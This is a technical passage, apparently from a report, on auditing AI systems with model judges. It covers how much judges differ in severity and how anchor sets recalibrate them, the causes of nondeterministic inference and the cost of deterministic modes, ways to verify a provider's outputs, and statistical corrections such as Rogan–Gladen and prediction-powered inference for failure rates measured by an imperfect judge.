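The most thorough study of differences between judges comes from education, a field that has long checked its human examiners. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges from four companies grade 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were English essays from an American collection. Each judge normally scored each essay three times, at a temperature of 0.7. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data.

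The judges differed most in severity, which is how far a grader's scores are below or above a reference on average. ENEM essays receive up to 1,000 points. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower than the human graders did, and Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points higher, a difference of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant differences, so subtracting 100 points from every score a judge gave would not change its correlation. An auditor who chose a judge by its correlation would not learn how many essays it would fail.

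Trained people differ much less than model judges. Two trained graders scored each English essay, and their average scores were about 1% of the score range apart. The averages of the 11 model judges spanned 15–33% of the range. Comparing the highest and lowest of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the difference, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much on a like-for-like measure of spread.

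How strictly the judges graded also depended on the wording of their instructions. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the ranking of judges from lenient to strict (rank correlation 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed it more (0.56). A judge that is lenient under one English rubric may therefore not be lenient under another.

Sunkavalli compared five older judges with their successors. All five changes shifted the average ENEM score by more than chance could explain:

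| Change of judge | Shift in average score, of 1,000 | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

The shifts go in different directions, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter, and the newer version was not always closer to the human graders. A company that graded the same essays before and after the move to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen scores fall by 133 points. Sunkavalli reached all the judges through Amazon's cloud service, so the shifts may come partly from the software that runs the models.

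Between the Portuguese and the English grading, the provider of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classed it as a legacy model and blocked accounts like Sunkavalli's from using it. The study had been sending each judge the same 12 essays at intervals to detect unannounced changes, and all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed. Its Portuguese scores survive, but nobody with such an account could rerun the grading.

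Two of the pre-registered hypotheses failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges ranked highest for agreement with human scores. The correction reversed 16 pairs in the ranking, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and random corrections produced differences of up to about 0.107. The test was too coarse to rule out smaller effects. Severity is a proven problem for pass marks and other absolute uses of a score, but it has not been shown to matter when choosing between judges by their agreement with people.

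The other failed hypothesis was "silent drift", the idea that a new version of a judge would differ in severity while its agreement with human scores stayed the same. Agreement changed too in four of the five cases, as the table shows, so an auditor who monitored only agreement would have noticed most of the changes. But an auditor can't tell from a fall in agreement whether the new judge is too strict or too lenient, or by how much.

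Sunkavalli also looked for a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences its separate marks for grammar, argument and so on. The planned comparison suggested that the judges were at least as prone to this as trained people. A later check on the same English essays suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect in the cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. An auditor whose rubric has several questions could do the same.

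### Recalibrating with an anchor set

An anchor set, which has fixed human labels, can show whether a change in the violation rate between two audits came from the audited system or the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that a change in the audited system alters the new transcripts but not the anchors, so if the judge's scores on the anchors move, the judge must have changed.

Sunkavalli tested this remedy on the ENEM essays. The simplest correction is to measure the average difference between a judge's scores and the human scores on the anchor essays, then subtract it from the judge's other scores. This reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A slightly more flexible correction, which also stretches or compresses the scale, reduced it to 154. A small anchor set therefore provides most of the benefit, but most of the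 error remains because a judge that is too strict on average is not equally strict about every essay.

The correction matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the uncorrected Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, if the human scores are taken as correct. Correcting it with 100 anchor essays reduced this to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The corrected judge still got 26% of essays wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study should make pass-or-fail decisions unaided.

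Anchors work better for averages. Calibrating each version of Claude Sonnet on 100 essays reduced the false decline from 133 points to an average of 0.1, and a single calibration would usually bring it within 13 points of zero. A small set of anchors can also reveal when a new version scores differently. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new judge would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two versions of Claude Opus would take about 100 essays. An auditor should therefore choose the number of anchors according to the size of shift that would affect the audit's conclusion.

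These tests of the remedy were not pre-registered, and they cover only essays. The anchors also need to resemble the material under audit. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, so subtracting the same number from every score would be wrong for both. Asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five separate marks changed the judges' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations for the same essays.

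Subtraction also fails to correct the scores if the new judge ranks items differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing the new judge on anchors before it scores anything important. If all the scores have shifted together, the auditor can calibrate. If the ranking has changed, the auditor has to rescore the old material with the new judge. If the new judge cannot distinguish good items from bad ones, the auditor should not use it.

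### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Sunkavalli's judges returned only scores. In many audits, the judge must also give a reason, which a company may want to challenge. In Shergadwala's study, four judges at temperature 0 assessed 320 outputs, 90 times each. They almost always repeated their verdicts but often changed their reasons. The study did not check whether the verdicts were right.

Shergadwala compared the judges' reasons by extracting the central element of each, such as a number, a quotation or the main assertion, and using software to group elements with nearly identical meanings. The stability of the reasons is the share of runs in the largest group. It was lowest when judges checked word limits, at 19% for performance reviews, which had a 200-word limit, and 30% for career statements. A judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next.

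The verdict stays the same because both counts are below 200. It could easily change for a text of 199 words, and a high agreement rate on texts much shorter or longer than 200 words wouldn't reveal that. Auditors can notice a problem when a judge's verdict changes between runs, but they have no reason to check a judge that returns "yes" every time, even if it invents the count.

Reasons were much more stable when the evidence was a definite item in the text. 96% of the reasons matched on whether a review mentioned at least two project examples, and 98% matched on whether it repeated a stated strength word for word. Stability ranged from 35% to 83% for questions of tone and style. The low figures are harder to interpret because a judge asked whether a career statement is action-oriented may cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on another, and both can be good evidence. The software also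 had to be strict enough to tell 155 from 156, so it may have counted some reasons as different when only their wording differed.

### What repetition can and cannot remove

Averaging several runs reduces the random part of a judge's variation. The dependability coefficient shows how much this helps. It comes from generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement that divides the variation in scores according to its source, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to model judges:

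dependability = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + error variance).

A dependability of 1 means that measurement error contributes nothing to the differences between scores. The error variance should include whatever the auditor expects to change next time. In Sunkavalli's ENEM data, the variance between essays was 13,716 and the variance between runs of the same judge was 1,877. If the same judge will always do the scoring, one run has a dependability of 13,716 ÷ (13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88. Averaging three runs divides the 1,877 by three and raises dependability to 0.96.

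If another judge might do the scoring, the differences between judges count as error too. Their severity, their disagreements about particular essays and their different reactions to the essay topics add 7,764 to the error variance. Running one judge repeatedly does nothing to reduce that:

| Scores that the auditor averages | Dependability if the same judge scores next time | Dependability if other judges score next time |
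|---|---|---|
| One run of one judge | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Three runs of one judge | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited runs of one judge | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| One run of each of 12 judges | Not applicable | 0.94 |

A company could correctly report a dependability of 0.96 for its own judge, and an outside auditor using a different judge could still get quite different scores. A study that uses a single judge and a single prompt can't provide the figures in the right-hand column. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that such data contain no variation between judges, so the judge's own errors can't be separated from the properties of the responses.

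Sunkavalli also found that setting the temperature to 0 removed 38–100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, but changed average severity by no more than 9 points. A judge that is 150 points too strict stays about that strict regardless of the temperature or the number of runs.

Repetition did not bring the judges up to human accuracy either. On each of the four English essay sets, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's error, averaged over three runs, with the typical difference between the two trained graders. The judge's error was smaller than that difference on one set and larger on the other three. On the first set, its error was 0.85 points, while the human graders typically differed by 0.63.

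In Tiwari's September 2026 study, the more consistent of two model judges was the less accurate. Two small open models scored 300 replies three times each, and nine people scored the same replies. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the replies, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. But LLaMA's scores were 27.7 points from the average human score on the 100-point scale, compared with 18.6 for Qwen's, mostly because LLaMA scored replies too high. The people agreed closely in their scores, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap.

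Two judges are too few to show a general trade-off between consistency and accuracy. Both models are also old, and they were scoring the output of GPT-2, a far weaker system than anyone would audit now. But the result does show that an auditor who picks the judge with the most consistent verdicts can end up with a less accurate one.

Using several judges averages out differences in severity and taste, as the last row of the table suggests, but not the mistakes they share. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared recent language models with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. On all seven sets of material with graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Noise in the labels could explain part of that. The cases in which Jev was most confident and wrong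 according to the labels are stronger evidence. In those cases, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. A majority vote among these judges would have confirmed nearly all of those errors.

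## Why the same model gives different outputs for the same input

Model judges sometimes change their verdicts between identical calls, even at temperature 0. The usual cause is rounding in the arithmetic that produces each word, which also affects the systems being audited. How much of this variation an auditor can remove depends mainly on who runs the model.

### From prompt to output

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It reads the text so far and calculates a score for every token it could write next. The software that runs the model converts these scores into probabilities:

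probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ temperature) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict, and "Yes" scores 2 while "No" scores 1. If no other token has a realistic chance, "Yes" has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 99.995% at temperature 0.1. The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

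At temperatures above 0, the software draws random numbers, which it generates from a starting number called a seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that most serving software multiplies random noise by the temperature, adds it to each possible token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed always produces the same noise. An auditor who fixes the seed or sets the temperature to 0 therefore removes chance from the choice of token, so if the output still changes, the scores must have changed.

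### Why the order of addition matters

Calculating the scores involves billions of additions and multiplications. Computers do these in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every step. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

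(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the computer can't store enough digits to add 0.1 to such a large number, so the 0.1 disappears. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. He also added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Those totals were all within 0.0000000000000001 of zero. Differences this small usually have no effect, because the top token's score normally exceeds the next one's by much more. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token can then change too, because each depends on the ones before it.

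### How other people's requests change the answer

Thinking Machines Lab mostly rejects the common explanation that a language model's outputs vary because the thousands of small units in a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. Software that runs language models rarely uses operations whose order depends on which unit finishes first. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results.

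The variation comes mainly from batching. To use its GPUs efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The arithmetic routines adapt to the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine that adds four numbers for each request. For a single request, the routine splits the work between two processors, which add two numbers each and then combine the results. For four requests, each processor handles whole requests and adds each one's four numbers from left to right.

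Suppose the four numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds them from left to right, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds them in two halves, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The same request can therefore give either total, depending on how many other people are using the server.

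A routine is *batch-invariant* if it gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. The routine in this example could do this by always adding in two halves, even when there are enough requests to keep both processors busy without splitting.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the explanation by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

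Both birthplaces are correct, so an auditor checking facts would have passed either answer at that point. But the final answer can change too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. A judge that writes its reasons before its verdict, as Shergadwala's judges did, could diverge between runs at any word.

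Besides batch size, splitting a long prompt into pieces or reusing stored calculations from an earlier request can change how a server groups the additions. Karvonen and colleagues describe a further problem in "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. If those parts have limited capacity, the other requests in the batch can affect where a token goes. Fixing the order of addition would not remove this difference, because it does not come only from rounding.

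### The cost of identical outputs

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they can't adapt to the load. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on one GPU, a small model normally took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, have added deterministic modes that an operator can turn on with a single setting. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, outputs are repeatable even above temperature 0 because each request can have its own seed. As of late 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its feature as beta and lists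 the supported hardware and tested models.

The slowdown can be much greater on large models. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's deterministic mode reduced tokens per second by up to 74%. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the two programs' deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as their normal modes. One customer's request for deterministic output can also slow down everyone else's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and total output fell by 56%.

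Several research systems from 2026 try to keep the faster routines. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries so that the routines always add in the same order. It produced 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode, but it wastes computation when few requests are active. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and layout of the batch. Detent fixes only the choices of routine that would otherwise depend on the batch, and it took 4–17% longer than normal operation after tuning for the expected load.

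These costs matter more to a company with millions of users than to an auditor. Sunkavalli's whole study of essay graders cost a few hundred dollars, so an audit of that size could probably afford a tenfold increase.

A bigger concern for auditors is that a deterministic mode may not work fully on their model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores stayed identical to the last bit across changes in the batch, the splitting of prompts and the reuse of stored calculations. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons of every kind, and one vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 batch tests. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3.

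Qin and colleagues do not think these mismatches are necessarily bugs, and different scores often lead to the same text. But an auditor who plans to rely on exact replay should first test the mode on the actual judge. Qin and colleagues also built a program, Vosti, with computer-checked proofs that these variations cannot change the scores if the compiler and hardware behave as assumed. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

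### What an outside auditor controls

Deterministic modes are available to whoever runs the server. An auditor who uses a model through a provider's service controls much less:

| What affects the output | Who controls it on the auditor's own server | Who controls it on a provider's service |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Auditor | Auditor, apart from any text the provider adds |
| Temperature | Auditor | Auditor, if the service accepts the setting |
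| Seed | Auditor | Auditor, if the service accepts one |
| Model version | Auditor | Provider, although the auditor can often request a dated version |
| Batch, hardware and serving software | Auditor | Provider |

Some services accept a seed, but it fixes only the noise, and the scores can still vary with the batch. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023, it promised only to try to make outputs repeatable. Its responses also included a "system fingerprint", a code that changed when the company altered its serving setup. An auditor could use the fingerprint to detect a change, but not to restore the earlier setup.

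Some newer models offer fewer settings. OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024, fixed the temperature at 1, so an auditor could not make them choose the most likely token every time. An audit procedure that specifies "temperature 0" may be impossible to follow with such a model.

The same model name can also refer to different versions over time. Providers often offer a general name that points to their currently preferred version, alongside dated names for particular versions. In October 2024, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from its May version to its August version. An auditor who had recorded only "gpt-4o" could have run the same check on different versions in September and November. A dated name avoids this problem until the provider retires that version.

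Even when a model's name includes a date, the provider may not be running the model correctly. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. At some of them, the model's tool use was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version. They also describe a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An auditor who used the service during those weeks could have recorded every available setting correctly and still not known that the judge was faulty.

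### Repeating the computation exactly

One solution is to fix everything that affects the arithmetic, so that someone else can repeat the computation and compare the results bit for bit. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *EigenAI*. They work at Eigen Labs, which offers the system as a service and so has a commercial interest in showing that exact repetition is practical.

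Each request to EigenAI specifies the type of GPU, the version of its driver, the container that holds the software, the seed and the rule for choosing tokens. The company running the model, called the operator, signs a receipt with a hash of the request and a hash of the output. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. An auditor can then check the output in four steps:

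1. Download the stored record and its receipt, and verify the operator's signature.
2. Start the same container with the same driver on the same type of GPU.
3. Run the request again with the recorded seed and settings.
4. Calculate the hash of the new output and compare it with the one in the receipt.

If the hashes match, the output is verified. In a formal dispute, a group of verifiers repeats the run, and the operator loses a deposit unless at least two-thirds of them get the same output. When runs repeat exactly, the verifiers only have to compare two strings of bytes.

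Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with the same type of GPU, Nvidia's H100, and hashed the output text together with its scores. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs, but none matched between the H100 and the older A100. The scores differed by only about 0.0000001, which would have changed the hashes even if every word was the same. An auditor therefore can't use an exact comparison to tell a harmless rounding difference from the use of a different model.

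EigenAI added only 1.8% to the response time, far less than the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, but the figures are not directly comparable because it is based on a different program, llama.cpp. Its test of batching was also fairly mild, with batch sizes varying by only 20% in either direction. The engineers found that faulty memory also caused variation, which no choice of routine could have fixed, so they turned on error correction.

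An outside auditor might still be unable to carry out the four steps. EigenAI encrypts the stored requests and outputs, and Alves and colleagues say that external auditors can check the hashes and signatures but can't read the text. To rerun a request, an auditor would need the text from the customer or access to the protected hardware that can decrypt it. The auditor would also need the model's weights (the numbers that define it), which companies with closed models do not release.

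### Accepting small numerical differences

The alternative is to repeat the computation on any suitable hardware available and allow for small differences. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the verifier use the same seed. Instead of generating a new answer, the verifier runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and the provider's answer, and calculates which token the model would have produced at each position.

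If the provider's token matches the verifier's, the difference at that position is zero. Otherwise, the difference is how far the provider's token scores below the verifier's choice, with the noise included in both scores. Suppose the verifier's totals are 14.21 for "New York", 14.20 for "Queens" and 9.00 for "Boston". The difference is 0.01 if the provider wrote "Queens" and 5.21 if it wrote "Boston". Rounding could easily explain the first difference but could not plausibly explain the second.

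The verifier checks the provider's existing answer token by token, so an early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. If the provider wrote "Queens" where the verifier would have written "New York", the verifier still reads "Queens" before checking the next token. If the verifier wrote its own answer instead, the two answers could have little in common after that point. Reading an existing answer is also typically three to five times faster than writing one.

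In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold, which it sets using trusted runs on hardware it considers acceptable. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect when a provider had replaced the model with a cheaper version that stores each weight in 4 bits.

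Smaller changes are harder to detect, especially if the verifier accepts several kinds of hardware. On one model, the method could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the provider and verifier used the same setup, but not when the trusted runs came from two types of GPU. For the same model, a popular alternative program differed from the reference about as much as a deliberate reduction in precision did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of the trusted runs in their main results, but they say users must decide which differences are acceptable. The tolerance is therefore part of the audit standard, and an auditor should set it before seeing the result.

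Many providers do not let customers set a seed. In that case, the verifier can calculate how likely its copy of the model was to produce the provider's tokens. This test may require five to ten times as many samples and is easier to cheat. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a degraded model so that its average score on this test matched the original's, the test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. An easier option for open models is to send requests at temperature 0, which needs no seed, and check the answers against a trusted copy.

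Another method, TOPLOC, checks the model's internal calculations. The provider records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer as a fingerprint, and the verifier recalculates them from the text. Karvonen and colleagues found that a verifier could use these fingerprints to detect a 4-bit model after a few tokens, though they say TOPLOC's standard threshold misses such changes. They also proposed their own fingerprint, which was at least as accurate as TOPLOC and required sending less data.

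Neither fingerprint can prove that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could write any answer, run it through the correct model and submit a perfect fingerprint. In the shop example, a provider could replace a reply promising a refund with a harmless one and still pass. Token-DiFR would probably catch the replacement, because it checks whether the model would have chosen those words with that seed.

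Cryptographic proofs could avoid the tolerance and the need to repeat the computation, but they are still far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes to generate a proof for a single token from a small model.

### What determinism leaves open

Both methods can show that a particular judge, with particular settings, produced a verdict, but they don't test whether the verdict is correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that returned zero for every score and the same token every time would be deterministic. They prove that Vosti's output is consistent, but not that Vosti runs the intended model correctly.

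Fixing the seed can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a judge would find a refund promise in an ambiguous reply from the shop's assistant with 60% of seeds and none with the other 40%. SGLang's default seed is 42, so in deterministic mode an auditor who kept the default would get the same verdict every time and might never notice that the case was close. Another auditor who chose seed 43 might get the opposite verdict, which would be just as repeatable. Setting the temperature to 0 would make the seed irrelevant, but the auditor would still see only one of the two verdicts.

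## Measuring a failure rate with an imperfect judge

How much a wrong verdict matters depends on the question. If the shop's auditor wants to know how often the assistant promises refunds, wrong verdicts do little harm as long as the auditor knows how common they are and can correct the total for them. But knowing how common they are isn't enough to establish whether the assistant promised a refund to a particular customer, because the verdict in that case could still be wrong.

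### Correcting the flagged rate

In the shop example, 10% of the 1,000 transcripts contain a refund promise, but the text search flags 5.9% of them and the judge flags 11.7% on average. Each figure combines the real violations that the check caught with the harmless transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

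flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the text search, the corrected rate is (0.059 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.50 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.049 ÷ 0.49 = 0.10. For the judge, it is (0.117 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.087 ÷ 0.87 = 0.10. Both calculations give the true rate, even though the text search misses half the violations.

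The size of the correction depends on how far missed cases and false alarms cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier missed 17.5% of the flawed add-ons in a labelled sample, but false alarms offset most of these misses, so the correction only raised the estimated share of flawed add-ons from 26.1% to 26.5%.

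An auditor can't count on a judge's errors cancelling out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated audits. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate where the errors cancelled. Intervals around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time.

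### Why the weaker check still costs more

The denominator is 0.49 for the text search and 0.87 for the judge, and a smaller denominator magnifies any mistake in the inputs more. If the auditor underestimates a check's specificity by one percentage point, the corrected estimate falls from 10% to 8.1% with the text search, but only to 9.0% with the judge.

Suppose the auditor measures sensitivity and specificity on another 200 transcripts, drawn at random, and human labellers find 20 violations and 180 harmless cases. If the judge flags 18 of the 20 violations, its estimated sensitivity is 0.90, but one more miss would have made it 0.85. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate includes this uncertainty:

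variance = (A + B + C) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

- A = flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) ÷ number of unlabelled transcripts
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of labelled harmless transcripts
- C = (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of labelled violations

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Before the division, the text search has a smaller standard error (1.5 percentage points) than the judge (1.7). The division raises the text search's standard error to 3.1 points and the judge's to 1.9.

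The auditor could also ignore both checks and use the share of violations among the 200 labelled transcripts, which has a standard error of 2.1 points. Adding the text search and the Rogan–Gladen correction therefore makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. They tested seven on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on which of two chatbot answers is better, and human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than any of the judges. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to improve on the estimate from human labels alone.

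### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure a model's average error on the labelled sample and subtract it from the model's result on everything else. For an audit,

estimated rate = flagged rate in the unlabelled transcripts − (flagged rate in the labelled sample − human violation rate in the labelled sample).

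The judge's flag rate is 1.7 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 11.7 − 1.7 = 10.0%. The text search's rate is 4.1 points too low, so its corrected estimate is 5.9 + 4.1 = 10.0%. This correction has no denominator to magnify the uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

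A very inaccurate check can still make the result less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the check's verdicts a weight, which it chooses to make the variance as small as possible. With a weight of 1 the method is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with a weight of 0 it uses only the human labels. Applied to the shop, with 1,000 unlabelled transcripts and 200 labelled ones, the formulas give these approximate standard errors:

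| Method | Text search, in points | Model judge, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| PPI++ | 1.7 | 1.4 |

With PPI++, the text search would need about 310 labels to be as precise as the judge is with 200. For estimating a rate, the choice between the two checks may therefore depend on whether the shop would pay for 110 extra labels to have a check it can replay exactly.

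Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the transcripts under audit. Many anchor sets contain a far higher proportion of violations than ordinary use does, so that the auditor can study the judge's errors. If half of the labelled transcripts were violations, the formula would give 15.2% for the judge and 30.4% for the text search, instead of 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 10% for both, because it uses a separately measured rate for each kind of error. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

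It also lets the auditor choose the mix of labels. When violations are uncommon, most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, so labelling more harmless transcripts helps. In the shop's case, Lee and colleagues' rule gives about four harmless transcripts for each violation. With 200 labels, that would reduce the judge's standard error to 1.9 points, from 2.1 with an equal split.

An auditor can also combine code with a judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, first counts the violations that code can verify. A judge then reviews the remaining records, and the benchmark corrects the judge's flagged rate using error rates measured on records of that kind:

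total rate = verified rate + (1 − verified rate) × corrected rate among the rest.

The verified rate is a lower bound that anyone can check by rerunning the code. The shop's text search couldn't provide a lower bound because 9 of its 59 flags are false.

### When the error rates differ between systems or groups

All these corrections assume that the check makes errors at the same rate on the labelled transcripts as on the others. Suppose the shop installs a new assistant that also promises refunds in 10% of conversations but words them less directly, so the text search catches 30% of the promises instead of 50%. The search now flags 3.9% of transcripts. If the auditor corrects this figure with the old error rates, the result is 5.9%, and the shop will believe the new assistant is much safer.

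Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which would be 0 for random guessing, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

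| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

No formula fully compensated for such a poor judge. The shared correction made a wrong estimate worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead, though its interval narrowly excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

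Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system before deciding whether to share them, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison. In mathematics, the difference in measured error rates was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction with the same judge produced a gap of 8.9 points between models that were 0.3 points apart.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups of users. If the judge misses more promises in Spanish than in English, a shared correction will make the assistant look safer for Spanish speakers than it is, so the auditor needs labelled transcripts in both languages. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends calibrating judges separately for each subject area and each quality they measure.

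A correction based on sensitivity and specificity cannot recover the failure rate from a check that never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant their company runs to take food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. With a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes 0 ÷ 0.

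The software around the judge was partly the cause. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use its notes or scores and failed a conversation only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules. An auditor should therefore measure the error rates of the whole procedure that produces the reported verdict, not just those of the judge.

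### Deciding a single case

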